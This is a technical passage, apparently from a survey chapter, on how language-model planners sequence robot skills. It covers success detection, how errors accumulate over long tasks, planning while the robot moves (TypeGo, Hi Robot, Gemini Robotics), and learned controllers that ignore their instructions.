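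Swapping blocks accounts for a large part of the gain. Models solved this task in 19 of 20 attempts with tools and in none without them. The tools for it combined several steps, including pressing a button, so the library already handled some of the sequencing. Without that task, the success rates are 42.5% with tools and 22.5% without. The researchers also added a special tool for pouring balls after the general one did poorly in a first round. The savings exclude the time and tokens used to write the tools.

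A person who used the same tools through a graphical interface succeeded in 23 of 25 attempts, so most of the models' remaining failures must come from how they used the tools. In folding, they often aimed the gripper at the very tip of a sleeve, where its fingers closed without catching any fabric.

Ge and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Astra with their tools on two real arms. It put a block in a bowl in all three trials, taking about a minute each time. In a separate evaluation by the group Robocurve, the same model took 2.5 minutes when it chose each hand position itself. The robots differed, and Robocurve had capped its arm at a quarter of full speed, so the difference in time is weak evidence of the tools' effect. In ten trials of each task, Ge and colleagues' robot succeeded every time at serving hot dogs and pouring blocks, eight times at folding clothes and seven times at tossing six scattered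 blocks into a bowl.

### Direct control without a skill library

Robocurve's test is an example of direct control, where a general-purpose model chooses every movement from camera images. Ordinary robot software still calculates the joint angles, but the model has no skill library to choose from. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 trials this way, although nobody had trained it for that robot.

GPT-6 Astra also did well on RoboDojo, the larger benchmark from which Ge and colleagues took their five tasks. In an evaluation reported by Li and colleagues, it averaged 22.5%, against 19.3% for the best of the 40 learned controllers on a September 2026 leaderboard. Those controllers were trained on robot demonstrations, and many were vision-language-action models, which turn images and an instruction directly into motion. GPT-6 Astra was behind on tasks that needed precision, memory or many steps.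 The weakness in memory may depend on the setup, because on a separate benchmark of memory tasks it succeeded in 92% of 800 attempts, against 61% for the best trained system.

Direct control often improves when the model can also write some code. In one RoboDojo study, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 29.7 to 50.3 after several changes, including letting it calculate positions in code and removing the limit on how many decisions it could make. Another system used both direct calls and programs. When it was retested without programs on 30 cases it had solved, it succeeded on 19. On a small physical robot arm, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts with direct hand movements, 40 when it wrote code, and 51 when that code passed grasping to a learned controller. The first condition used different supporting software, so the gain from 21 to 40 may not be due to code alone.

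### When to use each

Coding agents tend to choose between controlling a robot directly and writing a program based on how much time they have. In a benchmark called Embodied First Exam, they could do either with a simulated robot, or train a controller. When the simulation paused between their requests and they had only the robot's sensor data, they chose direct control in 61% of attempts. When the simulation kept running, they wrote a program in 97% of attempts.

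A program written in advance makes most sense for a chore that the robot will repeat many times and whose results code can measure. It also suits cases where the robot can't wait, as with a rolling ball. The program needs trial runs before anyone relies on it, and URAI's 24% illustrates the risk of using an untested one.

For a one-off request in an ordinary room, having the model choose the next step after each call looks better than having it write a program, if the robot can safely hold still while it waits for the model. This suits tasks where the next step depends on recognising something that nobody wrote a test for, such as a sponge on the floor. Attempts in URAI's simulator took between 9 and 20 minutes on average, which may be acceptable for folding laundry but is too slow for catching a glass before it rolls off the table.

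Direct control is mainly useful when the library has no suitable function and the job takes only a few movements. If the same movements are needed repeatedly, it's more efficient to have the model write a tool for them, as Ge and colleagues did.

The three approaches also work well together. Talwar and colleagues' model decided when to lower the hand, but ordinary code lowered it in small steps and stopped at the first contact, because waiting for the model at every step would have been too slow. The spill could be handled the same way, with the five-pass loop as a tool and the model checking the table each time the tool finished.

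## Deciding whether a step worked and when the task is finished

After each skill, the sequencing layer has to decide whether the skill worked and whether the whole task is finished. The answers can differ, since a robot may put one cup in the sink while two more remain on the table, or fail to pick up a can because someone has already thrown it away. The docking RAP had an explicit test for both. Early language-model planners such as SayCan often had neither, and stopped when the model chose "done".

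### Writing the results into the prompt

*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) gives the language model feedback as text. After each skill, the system adds a line to the prompt, which the model reads before choosing again. If the gripper misses a can, the prompt shows the attempt followed by "success: no", and the model will probably choose to try again. The text can come from a success detector, a list of the objects in view, or a person answering the robot's question. The model needs no extra training, only examples in the prompt.

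The team built three versions. In a simulator, an arm rearranged up to four blocks and three bowls while random noise disturbed its camera image, grasps and placements. Before the arm moved, the language model listed the conditions that had to be true at the end, such as each block being in the top left corner. After every move, a program checked these conditions against the simulator's exact positions and listed the ones that held. Over eight tasks with 50 attempts each, average success was 38% when the model received only a list of the objects present, 43% when it also received a report of whether its last move had worked, and 51% when the program's list of conditions replaced that report.

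That list is close to a success clause written by the language model. The program rechecks every condition after every move, so if a block gets knocked off a tower, it disappears from the list and the model can go back to it. A report on the last move alone wouldn't include that block.

The same experiment shows how much a controller's success depends on stopping at the right time. Huang and colleagues trained a controller on complete instructions for four of the tasks, but it had no way to stop by itself. It succeeded 15% of the time on average when it ran for a fixed number of steps, and 58% of the time when the simulator stopped it as soon as the task was complete. Much of the difference presumably came from the controller undoing its own finished work.

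A real robot arm had to finish a stack of three blocks and sort toy fruit from bottles, with ten runs of each task. A planner that looked at the scene only once, at the start, succeeded 20% of the time. Updating the object list after each step raised this to 45%, reporting success or failure instead raised it to 40%, and doing both raised it to 90%. Updating the list helped because two blocks were already stacked and the camera couldn't see the lower one, so a planner that never looked again might move one block and stop. The success reports made the robot repeat moves that had missed.

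The third version ran in SayCan's office kitchen, where people sometimes interfered to make a skill fail.

| Kind of task | SayCan | With success reports | With success and object reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up, undisturbed | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
| Fetching and carrying, undisturbed | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Drawers, undisturbed | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Picking up, disturbed | 12.5% | 25% | 33.3% |
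| Fetching and carrying, disturbed | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Drawers, disturbed | 0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| All | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

The 120 runs are spread over 18 combinations of method and condition, so most of these percentages are based on a handful of runs. A person also supplied the object lists, and the best automatic detector the team tried missed 28% of the objects. Still, the versions with feedback often recovered from a disturbance, while SayCan almost never did.

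The kitchen's learned success detector worked in two stages. One network compared images from before and after the skill and estimated the probability that the skill had succeeded. If the probability passed a threshold, a second network predicted from the same images which skill in the library the robot had just performed, and the step counted as a success only if the prediction matched the intended skill. Huang and colleagues added the second stage to reduce false successes. A false failure leads to an unnecessary retry, while a false success leaves the planner with wrong information about the room. In this version the prompt recorded only failures, so when the detector missed one, the prompt was the same as if the skill had worked.

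People could also change the task partway through. In one demonstration, a person gave the robot a new goal and then told it to finish the previous task. The planner switched correctly both times. When someone said "please stop", it chose "done", although no example in the prompt showed this. Huang and colleagues found such behaviour inconsistent. The planner sometimes ignored feedback and proposed skills for objects that weren't there. In the kitchen, the language model still ended the task by writing "done".

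### How errors add up over ten steps

Success detection matters so much for long tasks because the chance of at least one failure grows with each step. If a task has ten steps, each succeeds 95% of the time, and the robot never checks, the chance that all ten succeed is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%.

Now add a detector that catches 80% of failures and lets the robot retry a failed step once. A step then succeeds if it works the first time, or if it fails, the detector notices and the retry works:

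$$0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.80 \times 0.95 = 0.988, \qquad 0.988^{10} = 0.886.$$

Task success rises from 60% to 89%. This assumes that steps fail independently, that a retry is as likely to work as the first attempt, that a failure does no lasting damage, that one uncorrected failure ruins the task, and that the detector never mistakes a success for a failure. Different assumptions would change the result considerably.

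| Detector and retries | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 95.0% | 59.9% |
| Catches 80% of failures, one retry | 98.8% | 88.6% |
| Catches 80%, unlimited retries | 99.0% | 90.1% |
| Catches every failure, one retry | 99.75% | 97.5% |
| Catches 80%, one retry that works half the time | 97.0% | 73.7% |
| Catches 80%, one retry, but also flags 10% of successes, and half of those repeats spoil the result | 94.05% | 54.1% |

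Most of the remaining failures are ones the detector missed, so a better detector helps more than extra retries. Retries also help less when the cause persists, for example when a can is too heavy for the gripper. In the last row, the robot does worse than with no detector because it keeps repeating steps it has already completed. A single accuracy figure for a detector can therefore be misleading, because it doesn't give separate rates for false successes and false failures or show what a needless repeat would do.

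### Judging success from video

General-purpose vision-language models can now judge whether many tasks have succeeded without a detector trained for each one. In *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, Graesser and Xu (2026) write that success detection lets a robot choose between retrying a step and moving on. Objects can hide one another and instructions can be vague, so their model combines several camera views, for example to tell whether a blue pen has gone into a black pen holder.

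Its successor, Gemini Robotics ER 2, came out in July 2026 and judges success from video, which can show a slip or spill that a single picture might miss. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports results for two related abilities. Moment finding means identifying when a key event happens in a video, such as a cup becoming full. The model was 91.3% accurate at this, and its answers were off by 0.96 seconds on average. Progress classification means assigning a video to one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100% complete. The model chose the right band 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

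Google's developer documentation, *Video understanding*, shows how a robot's software would use these abilities. For moment finding, the software prompts the model for the time when the task was successfully completed. The model returns that time in seconds, or an empty value if the task was never completed. For progress, it returns the band for the last frame.

The top progress band can't show by itself that a task is done. A light bulb that needs another half turn could fall in the same band as one that is tight. An error of one second is harmless when a robot is putting away blocks, but if it is pouring coffee at 50 millilitres a second, it will pour 50 millilitres too much or too little. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 was more accurate at detecting success than the other models they compared. They don't say who labelled the videos or how often the model reported a false success or a false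 failure, so the model's figures can't go into the ten-step calculation. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), lists success detection as an intended use but tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare.

Independent tests better show how such judges perform on unfamiliar robots. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, using the outcome labels originally recorded by people or simulators. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. The harmful detector in the last row of the table above would score 0.85.

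The models did well when the outcome depended on which object had visibly moved. On assembly tasks, where success depended on contact between parts, none scored above 0.60. When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to report success, and more reasoning didn't correct this. Cropping the video to the region that decided the outcome raised the best model's score by about two points. The five models trained to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest.

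Those general-purpose models are no longer the strongest available, but newer models have not removed the problem of unfamiliar settings. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) compared a specialised judge, also called RoboJev, with newer general-purpose models. On 268 attempts by a kind of robot RoboJev had seen in training, it reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2%. GPT-6 Astra reached 93.3% with fewer images, a gap small enough to be chance. On 459 attempts from laboratories and robot setups outside its robot training, RoboJev fell to 78.2%, slightly below the 79.4% of the model it was adapted from. On those attempts GPT-6 Astra, again with fewer images, ranked successes above failures slightly less reliably than RoboJev.

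Some outcomes can't be judged from video. Chen had one person label 200 videos that hobbyists and researchers had shared online, and 65 were too ambiguous to label. A detector that can only output yes or no will still output one of them for such a video. Chen also found that judging from the final frame alone was much less reliable than using ten frames from the whole attempt.

### Following a fixed protocol

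Robo-MLT, a system for medical laboratories, shows why the history of a task matters. In one of its tasks, the robot grips a blood sample tube, removes and discards the cap, brings the tube to an analyser, inserts it, withdraws it after the test and throws it away. The tube looks almost the same just before insertion and just before withdrawal, but the robot has to move it in opposite directions.

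*Robo-MLT* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the plan as an ordered list with a pointer to the current skill. A language model writes the list from the laboratory protocol and a picture of the bench. A small learned monitor receives the current skill's name and six recent sets of camera images, taken 0.75 seconds apart. It estimates the probability that the skill is complete and the probability that the robot can no longer complete it. If the probability of completion is at least 0.6 in two consecutive checks, the pointer moves to the next skill. If the probability that the robot can no longer complete the skill is at least 0.8 in three consecutive checks, the language model rewrites the remaining steps. It also rewrites them if a skill lasts more than 30 seconds.

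The team tested the monitor's timing on 50 recordings of the blood-analysis task, using 335 skill boundaries that people had marked when they recorded the demonstrations. Switching too early is a kind of false success, because the robot moves on before the step is complete.

| Monitor | On time | Early | Late | Missed | Recordings with every switch on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max, without task training | 96 | 220 | 14 | 5 | 10 of 50 |
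| Trained monitor, one set of images | 172 | 148 | 12 | 3 | 18 of 50 |
| Trained monitor, six sets | 333 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 48 of 50 |
| Trained monitor, eight sets | 309 | 0 | 26 | 0 | 32 of 50 |

With one set of images, the monitor often couldn't tell a nearly complete skill from one that had just finished. With eight sets, it was often late because most of the images still showed the previous movement. The general-purpose model switched early at two thirds of the boundaries, which fits the bias towards success that Navasardyan and colleagues found.

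On the real robot, the complete system succeeded in 82% of 50 blood-analysis runs and 70% of 50 tube-sorting runs. With Qwen3.7-Max as the monitor, the rates fell to 38% and 44%. When a person moved the pointer by hand, the rates were 80% and 74%. The trained monitor therefore did about as well as a person, and most of the remaining failures came from the robot's movements.

Zeng and colleagues also had someone take the tube out of the gripper during a run. The robot still processed all the remaining samples in 35 of 40 runs. It did so in only 24 when it had to wait for the 30-second timeout to detect the loss, and in none when it couldn't revise the plan. The monitor was trained on this kind of interruption, in the same room and with the same objects, so the recovery rate may be lower for other mishaps. It would also need new demonstrations and retraining to handle a new laboratory operation.

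### Keeping a record of confirmed results

A pointer works when the steps have a fixed order. A robot collecting cans may discover more of them as it goes, so ADM-Planner keeps a record for each object. The record shows whether a can has been observed, assigned, grasped or delivered, or an attempt on it has failed. The system marks a can as "grasped" or "delivered" only after a confirmed skill result. If a skill fails, the system reconsiders that can but keeps the results for the others. The loop runs until every required object has reached its final status, which gives the whole task an explicit success test.

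Xiao and colleagues tested the memory in a simulated world with up to 14 containers, where some moved during the task and reports could be late, missing or false. A simple fixed rule chose the next container, so these runs did not test a language model. In the hardest setting, the system completed all 100 missions with its current records, 62 with only the initial map and 11 with no memory. It completed 97 when it kept every past observation, a difference that could be chance, but the planner then had about 24 times as much text to read. They also ran the full system on a real robot in four settings, from a narrow passage to an outdoor area at night, and it delivered five containers each time.

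Those results measure completed missions, not errors in confirming a grasp or delivery, and any such error makes the record wrong. The real robot confirms a grasp from the position of its gripper motor, which shows that something is between the fingers but not that it is the right can. The system doesn't let a new camera observation cancel a confirmed delivery. This keeps a bad detection from sending the robot back to a can it has already delivered, but if a can rolls out of the station, the record will still list it as delivered.

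### What the mistakes look like

A robot that stops early leaves part of the job undone and reports that it has finished. In *Robo-Harness K1* (2026), a Gemini model working only from ordinary camera images failed 50 of 60 simulated tasks. In 17 of those failures it submitted "done" on an unsolved task, and in another 25 it ran out of steps. In the same study, a version with additional perception tools raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 63.3% to 93.3% but increased the average time from 4.5 to 7.3 minutes, partly because the model looked and corrected itself more often.

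The opposite mistake is repeating a finished step. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, controllers without an explicit plan sometimes kept trying to insert a tube that was ready to come out, until the procedure stalled. A person in the room can easily notice repetition, and it often only wastes time, but it can do harm, as when a robot pours a second cup of water into a full glass.

Accepting a plausible but wrong result is harder to notice, because the robot looks as if it has done its job. In tube sorting, Robo-MLT's most common error was to put a tube on the wrong plate. The monitor did not detect this, since the robot had picked up a tube, carried it and put it down in the expected order. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examined simulated attempts that the system had flagged as successes. Of 500 attempts at passing an object between grippers, 238 were false successes,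 as were 159 of 500 attempts at inserting an object. The experiment varied the objects' friction widely, so these rates don't apply to ordinary robots, but they show that many attempts flagged as successes can be failures.

### When a hand-written test is better

An explicit test is preferable when a sensor measures the outcome directly and the camera doesn't. The assembly results in *FailBench* indicate that it is hard to judge from video whether a plug is fully seated, but a force sensor or an electrical connection can show whether it is. Explicit tests also make sense for a chore that a robot repeats hundreds of times with the same objects, because engineers can measure how often the test is wrong and adjust it. They need that measured error rate, rather than a general description of a model's accuracy, when a false success could injure someone.

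Such a test is only as reliable as its definition of success, as with the RAP that counted a demolished door as open. For requests such as folding a shirt neatly, a vision-language model is often the only practical way to check the result, other than asking the person who made the request.

A language model can also write the explicit checks. In *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (2026), a model writes a behavior tree, and the robot uses object detection for checks as it executes the tree. A real arm completed 77 of 80 trials on four tabletop tasks, and 38 of 40 when objects were moved during the trial. Each detection call took about half a second, which made frequent checks practical.

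## Running a slow language model above fast controllers

Some tasks go wrong if the robot has to wait for a language model to reply. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this wait by giving coding agents the same 54 simulated tasks twice. The simulation paused while the model reasoned in one version and kept running in the other.

| Model | Tasks solved, simulation paused | Tasks solved, simulation running |
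|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 4 |

Each agent had one attempt at each version, so the figure for any one model is rough, but the total fell from 48 to 26. The researchers chose these tasks because timing matters in them, and the drop would presumably be smaller for a task like tidying a shelf. However, some of the heavier simulations ran at a fraction of real speed, which gave the models more time than they would have on a real robot.

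In one task, a game of soccer, agents with a graphics processor and a training library trained a separate controller to play, and only trained controllers won. Like the roboticists of the 1990s, the agents left fast reactions to a controller that acts without deliberating.

### Sequencer or deliberator?

Under Gat's rule, the time a sequencer has to compute depends on the robot's skills as well as its surroundings. A model that replies in three seconds can easily keep up with skills that last a minute, such as driving down a corridor, but if each skill lasts one second, the robot could finish three before the model replies. Gat based the rule on experience with robots rather than theory, and accepted that a fast enough planner could even go in the controller, though nobody had one at the time.

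By Gat's standard, a language model that does a sequencer's job still counts as a deliberator if the robot could change skills several times before the model replies. Many planners have the robot stand still between skills, so no skill changes happen while the model computes. Such a planner qualifies as a sequencer in a literal sense, but the robot's surroundings can still change while it waits. For example, a pan on the stove keeps heating.

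Gat's own architecture, ATLANTIS, suggests a better arrangement. Its sequencer was in charge and sent the deliberator specific queries while the robot kept working. A slow language model can do the deliberator's job without breaking the rule, as long as something faster decides when to consult it and what the robot does in the meantime.

### Planning while the robot moves

TypeGo, the system by Chen and colleagues that takes its hierarchy from the three-layer architecture, works roughly this way. It runs four loops at the same time on a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot.

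| Loop | Job | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Starts, pauses and stops tasks | Every 2 seconds |
| Task decomposer | Splits a task into subtasks and revises them | Every 2 seconds |
| Action planner | Turns the current subtask into skill calls | When a call is needed |
| Reflex loop | Checks for events that need an instant reaction | 100 times a second |

Language models drive the first three. Suppose the user asks the robot to find an apple, report back, and take a picture whenever it sees a ball. The task decomposer writes two subtasks, each with a success criterion in plain words. The first subtask's criterion is "Found, or nowhere left to search". The decomposer also writes a rule that the robot should take a picture whenever it sees a ball, and the action planner watches for balls during both subtasks.

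The action planner has two parts that run in parallel. One generates skill calls and adds them to a queue of up to three, and the other takes them off the queue and runs them. For example, while the robot is getting up, the generator is already writing the next two steps, which are to search for the apple and then approach it if it's visible or move on if it isn't.

To see what this saves, suppose the model needs $L$ seconds to choose a step and each skill takes $T$ seconds. A planner that waits for each skill to finish leaves the robot idle for $L$ seconds every time. A planner that works ahead leaves it idle for only

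$$\max(0,\; L - T).$$

Suppose the model takes $L = 1.25$ seconds to choose a skill and the robot takes $T = 3$ seconds to run it. If the robot waits for each choice, ten skills take $10 \times 4.25 = 42.5$ seconds. If the model chooses the next skill while the current one runs, they take $1.25 + 30 = 31.25$ seconds, because the robot waits only for the first choice.

The drawback of queuing skills is that the robot acts on older decisions. With three-second skills and a full queue, a step may start about nine seconds after the model chose it, and by then the apple may be gone. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by letting a step contain several alternatives, each with a condition that the system tests just before running the step.

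They call the action planner the sequencer, but Gat put algorithms that store predictions about the future in the deliberator, and a queue of steps for scenes the robot hasn't reached yet is a set of predictions. The part that empties the queue best fits Gat's description of a sequencer. It takes the next step from the queue, tests the conditions against the current scene and dispatches the skill that fits. It sometimes has to call a language model to test a condition written in words, which may explain some of the delay that remains in practice.

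### Reflexes and control of the body

No queue helps when someone steps in front of the robot. For such cases, the user writes a rule in ordinary language, and a language model translates it into two short Python functions before the robot needs it. A rule that tells the robot to step back half a metre when anything comes within 20 centimetres might become the following (the function names are invented):

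```
def condition(scene):                  # runs 100 times a second
    return scene.distance_ahead < 0.2  # metres

def action(robot):
    robot.move_backward(0.5)           # a skill the robot already has
```

The reaction itself involves no language model. If the condition is true, the reflex loop pauses any task that needs the same part of the body, runs the action and lets the task resume. Alfred, Gat's contest robot, had a similar shortcut. Gat would have preferred to handle collisions in the sequencer, but by the time Alfred detected one, its motors were already straining against the obstacle, so the code for backing away went in the controller.

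A reflex must be simple to be fast, so it can fire when nobody wants it to. The reflex above would also make the robot back away from a person who bends down to pat it.

TypeGo also has to stop two tasks from steering the robot at once. Every skill lists which part of the body it uses. Only one task at a time can control movement, sounds wait in a queue, and skills that need neither can run together. A task keeps control of movement even between skills, because its next step might be to take a photograph, which would blur if another task moved the robot. Most skills have to stop within a fixed time when the system interrupts them, but a few, such as standing up, have to run to the end.

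### What the measurements compare

Chen and colleagues tested TypeGo on five tasks, ten times each, against two simpler planners with the same skills. One chose each step only after the previous skill had finished. The other wrote the whole plan at the start and followed it without revising it. All three used GPT-5.4, except for one part of TypeGo.

| | TypeGo | Step by step | Whole plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
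| Successes out of 50 | 44 | 42 | 39 |
| Seconds to first action | 0.87 | 1.46 | 3.27 |
| Seconds of waiting between skills | 0.62 | 1.25 | 0.01 |
| Total time, relative to TypeGo | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| Tokens, relative to TypeGo | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.05 |

The two headline results are measured against different planners. The delay per step is 50% less than with the step-by-step planner, while the time to the first action is 73% less than with the planner that writes the whole plan first. Compared with the step-by-step planner, the time to the first action is 40% less. A plan written in advance has almost no delay between steps.

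The time to first action also makes the system look quicker than it is, because a smaller, faster model, GPT-OSS-120B, picks one skill immediately while the main planners are still working. This first move matched the eventual plan in only about 60% of cases. A wrong first move does little harm when a robot dog briefly turns the wrong way, but it would matter more for an arm holding a full cup.

TypeGo was faster than the step-by-step planner but hardly more successful. The planners differed most on two tasks, handling a blocked path and searching for a chair in the hallway. The whole-plan method failed all ten blocked-path trials, while TypeGo recognised and reported the problem in eight. In the chair search, the whole-plan method succeeded nine times and the others six, because its plan sent the robot to the hallway first, while the others stopped to inspect chairs they could already see.

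The results come from one robot with no arms, whose skills compete only for control of its walking. The system used about three times as many tokens as step-by-step planning and twenty times as many as a single plan. I expect the idea to carry over to other robots, since it depends only on skills taking longer to run than the model takes to respond, but a robot with two hands would have many more conflicts between skills to manage.

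### When a new request replaces the old one

A robot that accepts requests at any time needs a policy for the task it was already doing. Many schedulers give each task a priority number, which determines which task runs but not whether the interrupted task should resume later. TypeGo decides this by where the new task came from. A new instruction from the user ends the old task permanently, while an event that the robot notices only pauses it until the new task is done. For example, a standing guideline may allow the robot to pause any non-urgent task when a person is nearby. A robot looking for a ball then stops to play with the person and resumes its search afterwards.

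The user can override the default by asking. In one test, someone told the robot to stop, check what was on its left and then resume. This took 1.42 seconds longer than the two activities would have taken separately, and the action planner spent 1.2 of those seconds refilling its queue. A reflex that avoided an obstacle added 0.05 seconds. In another test, someone asked how many places the robot had explored, and it answered without interrupting its search, so the replacement rule presumably applies only when both tasks need the same part of the body.

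In the formula that Winikoff and colleagues proposed, a goal ends when its success or failure condition becomes true. But a user can replace a task before either happens. The ball may be easy to find in the next room, but the user now wants something else. A system that kept every unfinished goal would resume the search as soon as it was free, so the robot needs a way to drop a goal that is still achievable.

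TypeGo's default will sometimes drop a task the person still wants done. If someone asks a robot to get the door while it is searching for their keys, they probably still want the keys. Resuming the old task by default would also sometimes be wrong, since a robot told to come and sit quietly shouldn't go back to vacuuming a minute later. The wording often doesn't show which the person wants, so it might be worth asking a short question when the old task was important.

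### Sending phrases to a learned controller

TypeGo's skills are functions that programmers wrote and tested. Another family of systems uses a single vision-language-action model as the skill library, and the upper model sends it whatever short phrase fits the situation.

*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example of this arrangement, built at the company Physical Intelligence. The upper model receives camera images and the user's request, such as a vegetarian sandwich without pickles, and writes a command such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". The lower model, π0, turns the command and its own camera images into movement. The upper model writes a new command every second, or immediately if the user speaks. If someone says "that's not trash" as the robot lifts a bowl, the next command can be to put it back. Once the robot has dealt with the correction, the user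 can signal it to return to the earlier task, so the system doesn't have to infer when to resume.

The team trained both models on demonstrations cut into one- to three-second pieces, each labelled with a short command. To prepare the upper model for real requests, they gave a large vision-language model each scene with its label and had it generate something a person might have said beforehand. For example, a picture of a hand reaching for a KitKat could yield a request for something sweet.

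Hi Robot's upper model issues short commands and makes a new decision every second, so the robot rarely completes more than one skill per decision. The model is therefore close to a sequencer in speed as well as function. Its small size, about three billion parameters, helps it run this fast.

Shi and colleagues tested Hi Robot on clearing tables, making sandwiches and collecting groceries, running each method 20 times per task. An evaluator who didn't know which method was running judged whether each command fitted the request and the scene. Hi Robot's commands were correct over 40% more often than those of GPT-4o, which used the same controller and was given a list of the controller's most common commands. GPT-4o often lost track once the robot started moving, and once gave the nonsensical command to pick up the Bermuda Triangle.

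When a human expert typed the commands instead, the controller carried them out with almost no errors. Most of the remaining failures therefore came from choosing the wrong command, at least on tasks like those in the training data.

Physical Intelligence's next model, π0.5 (2025), put both jobs in one network, which first writes the next subtask as text and then produces the movement for it. Helix (2025), from the humanoid robot company Figure, kept two networks but replaced the phrase passed between them with a list of numbers. Its slow model runs at 7 to 9 updates a second and its controller at 200. Numbers can carry details that are hard to put into words, such as the angle of a grasp. But a person can't read them or type better ones, so nobody could repeat Shi and colleagues' test with the human expert on such a system.

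### Gemini Robotics from 1.5 to 2.5

Google DeepMind's robots also use two models, but the upper one sends larger tasks. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a reasoning model, called the orchestrator, that can call the controller as a tool with any phrase. Given the task of packing for a trip to London, the orchestrator checks the weather forecast and sends the controller an instruction to put the rain jacket in the suitcase. The controller divides this into segments of a few seconds, such as picking up the jacket, and can write out still smaller movements as text before making them.

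Part of the sequencing has thus moved from the orchestrator to the controller. In one run, a humanoid was packing objects into a bag. Once it had grasped a tennis ball, its controller switched to putting the ball in the bag without a signal from the orchestrator. When a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left, the controller's next written step was to pick up the bottle with the left hand. The orchestrator can run slowly because the controller handles the next few seconds by itself.

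The team compared the arrangements on eight long tasks, including sorting rubbish using a web search and restoring a desk to an earlier state. The controller alone earned at most 44% of the available progress credit, while the full system often earned close to 80%. These scores include credit for partly finished tasks, so the rate of complete success would be lower.

Changing only the orchestrator cut the failure rate by about half, from 44.5% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, to 22% with the specialised reasoning model.

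| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a subtask too early or late | 6% | 4% |
| Controller did not complete the subtask | 13% | 9% |

The difference in the last row is curious because the controller was the same. The better orchestrator may have given it clearer phrases or easier subtasks, or the difference may be noise. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) argues that the value of such reasoning models has to be demonstrated in a complete system, and this comparison is a fair example of how to do that.

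Slow answers were a problem for judging progress as well as for planning. In one test, the team ran models on recordings of robots at five frames a second and scored each model on its latest available answer at each moment. Many models took so long that their answers no longer described what the robot was doing.

By July 2026, Gemini Robotics ER 2 could reason about the next step while the robot carried out the current one, much as TypeGo does. Hansen and Xu report that developers declare controllers and navigation functions as tools and stream video to the model continuously, which avoids pauses between steps. They tested the model with a real controller, a simulated one and a person steering the robot remotely, and it beat its predecessor with all three. Using a person as the controller reverses Shi and colleagues' experiment and shows how well the upper model does when the lower level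 is about as capable as it can be.

Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes tasks that take several minutes and hundreds of decisions, which suggests a decision every second or so. The release also included a smaller controller that runs on the robot, for places where a network connection is slow or missing.

Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced the latest controller on November 10. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), in a test at two Mercedes-Benz plants, an Apollo 2 humanoid picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed. ER kept track of the workflow while 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and together they succeeded 96% of the time. Google DeepMind didn't publish the number of trials or the time per part. If the 96% applies to each container, a person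 would still have to correct one in 25, which is a lot for a production line.

### Whether the controller follows the phrase

A two-level system works only if the controller follows the phrase it receives, and learned controllers sometimes respond to the scene instead. Shi and colleagues saw this when they gave full requests directly to π0. When told to clear away only the yellowish things, it often cleared the whole table. Its training data for this task consisted of complete table clearings, so it had learned to take everything. Training it on the invented requests as well didn't fix the problem.

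Such habits are likely because of how these controllers learn. Suppose that in every demonstration with a bowl on the table, the person picked up the bowl. The network can then predict the right movement from the picture alone, so training doesn't reward it for using the instruction. The fault stays hidden until someone asks for a different object, such as a spoon, while a bowl is on the table.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested for it by altering LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks on which controllers scored above 90%. Under the hardest changes, success fell to zero. Controllers still made grasping movements after the researchers had swapped the target for an unrelated object, and they moved the same way when the instruction was gibberish. They had trained on a small set of scenes, so larger controllers with more varied data may follow instructions better.

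Ordinary tests of language understanding can fail to detect a controller that ignores its instructions. The tests in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* include paraphrases, typos and other languages, and the new controller did better on them than its predecessors. But a controller that ignores the words would also pass a paraphrase test, because the correct movement is the same for every wording. A more informative test keeps the scene fixed and changes the task, as Shi and colleagues did when they asked for only the trash on one occasion and only the dishes on another.

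The results also suggest a remedy. The same controller that ignored "only the yellowish things" followed the expert's short commands almost perfectly. If an upper model names one object at a time, the controller has less chance to revert to its default behavior, but the upper model has to make a decision every second or two.

### Requests the controller can't meet

When the planner chooses from a fixed list of skills, software can reject a call to any other skill before the arm moves. A vision-language-action model accepts any phrase as a command, so if it is told to unscrew a jar, which it has not been trained to do, it still moves the robot. The planner can detect the problem only from the failed attempt.

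Each of Hi Robot's two models learns what the other can do only from training examples. Shi and colleagues suggest giving the upper model more information about how well the controller completes each command, which would restore something like SayCan's affordance scores. For their GPT-4o baseline, they more simply put a list of common commands back in the prompt, which gave up the flexibility that free phrases were meant to provide.

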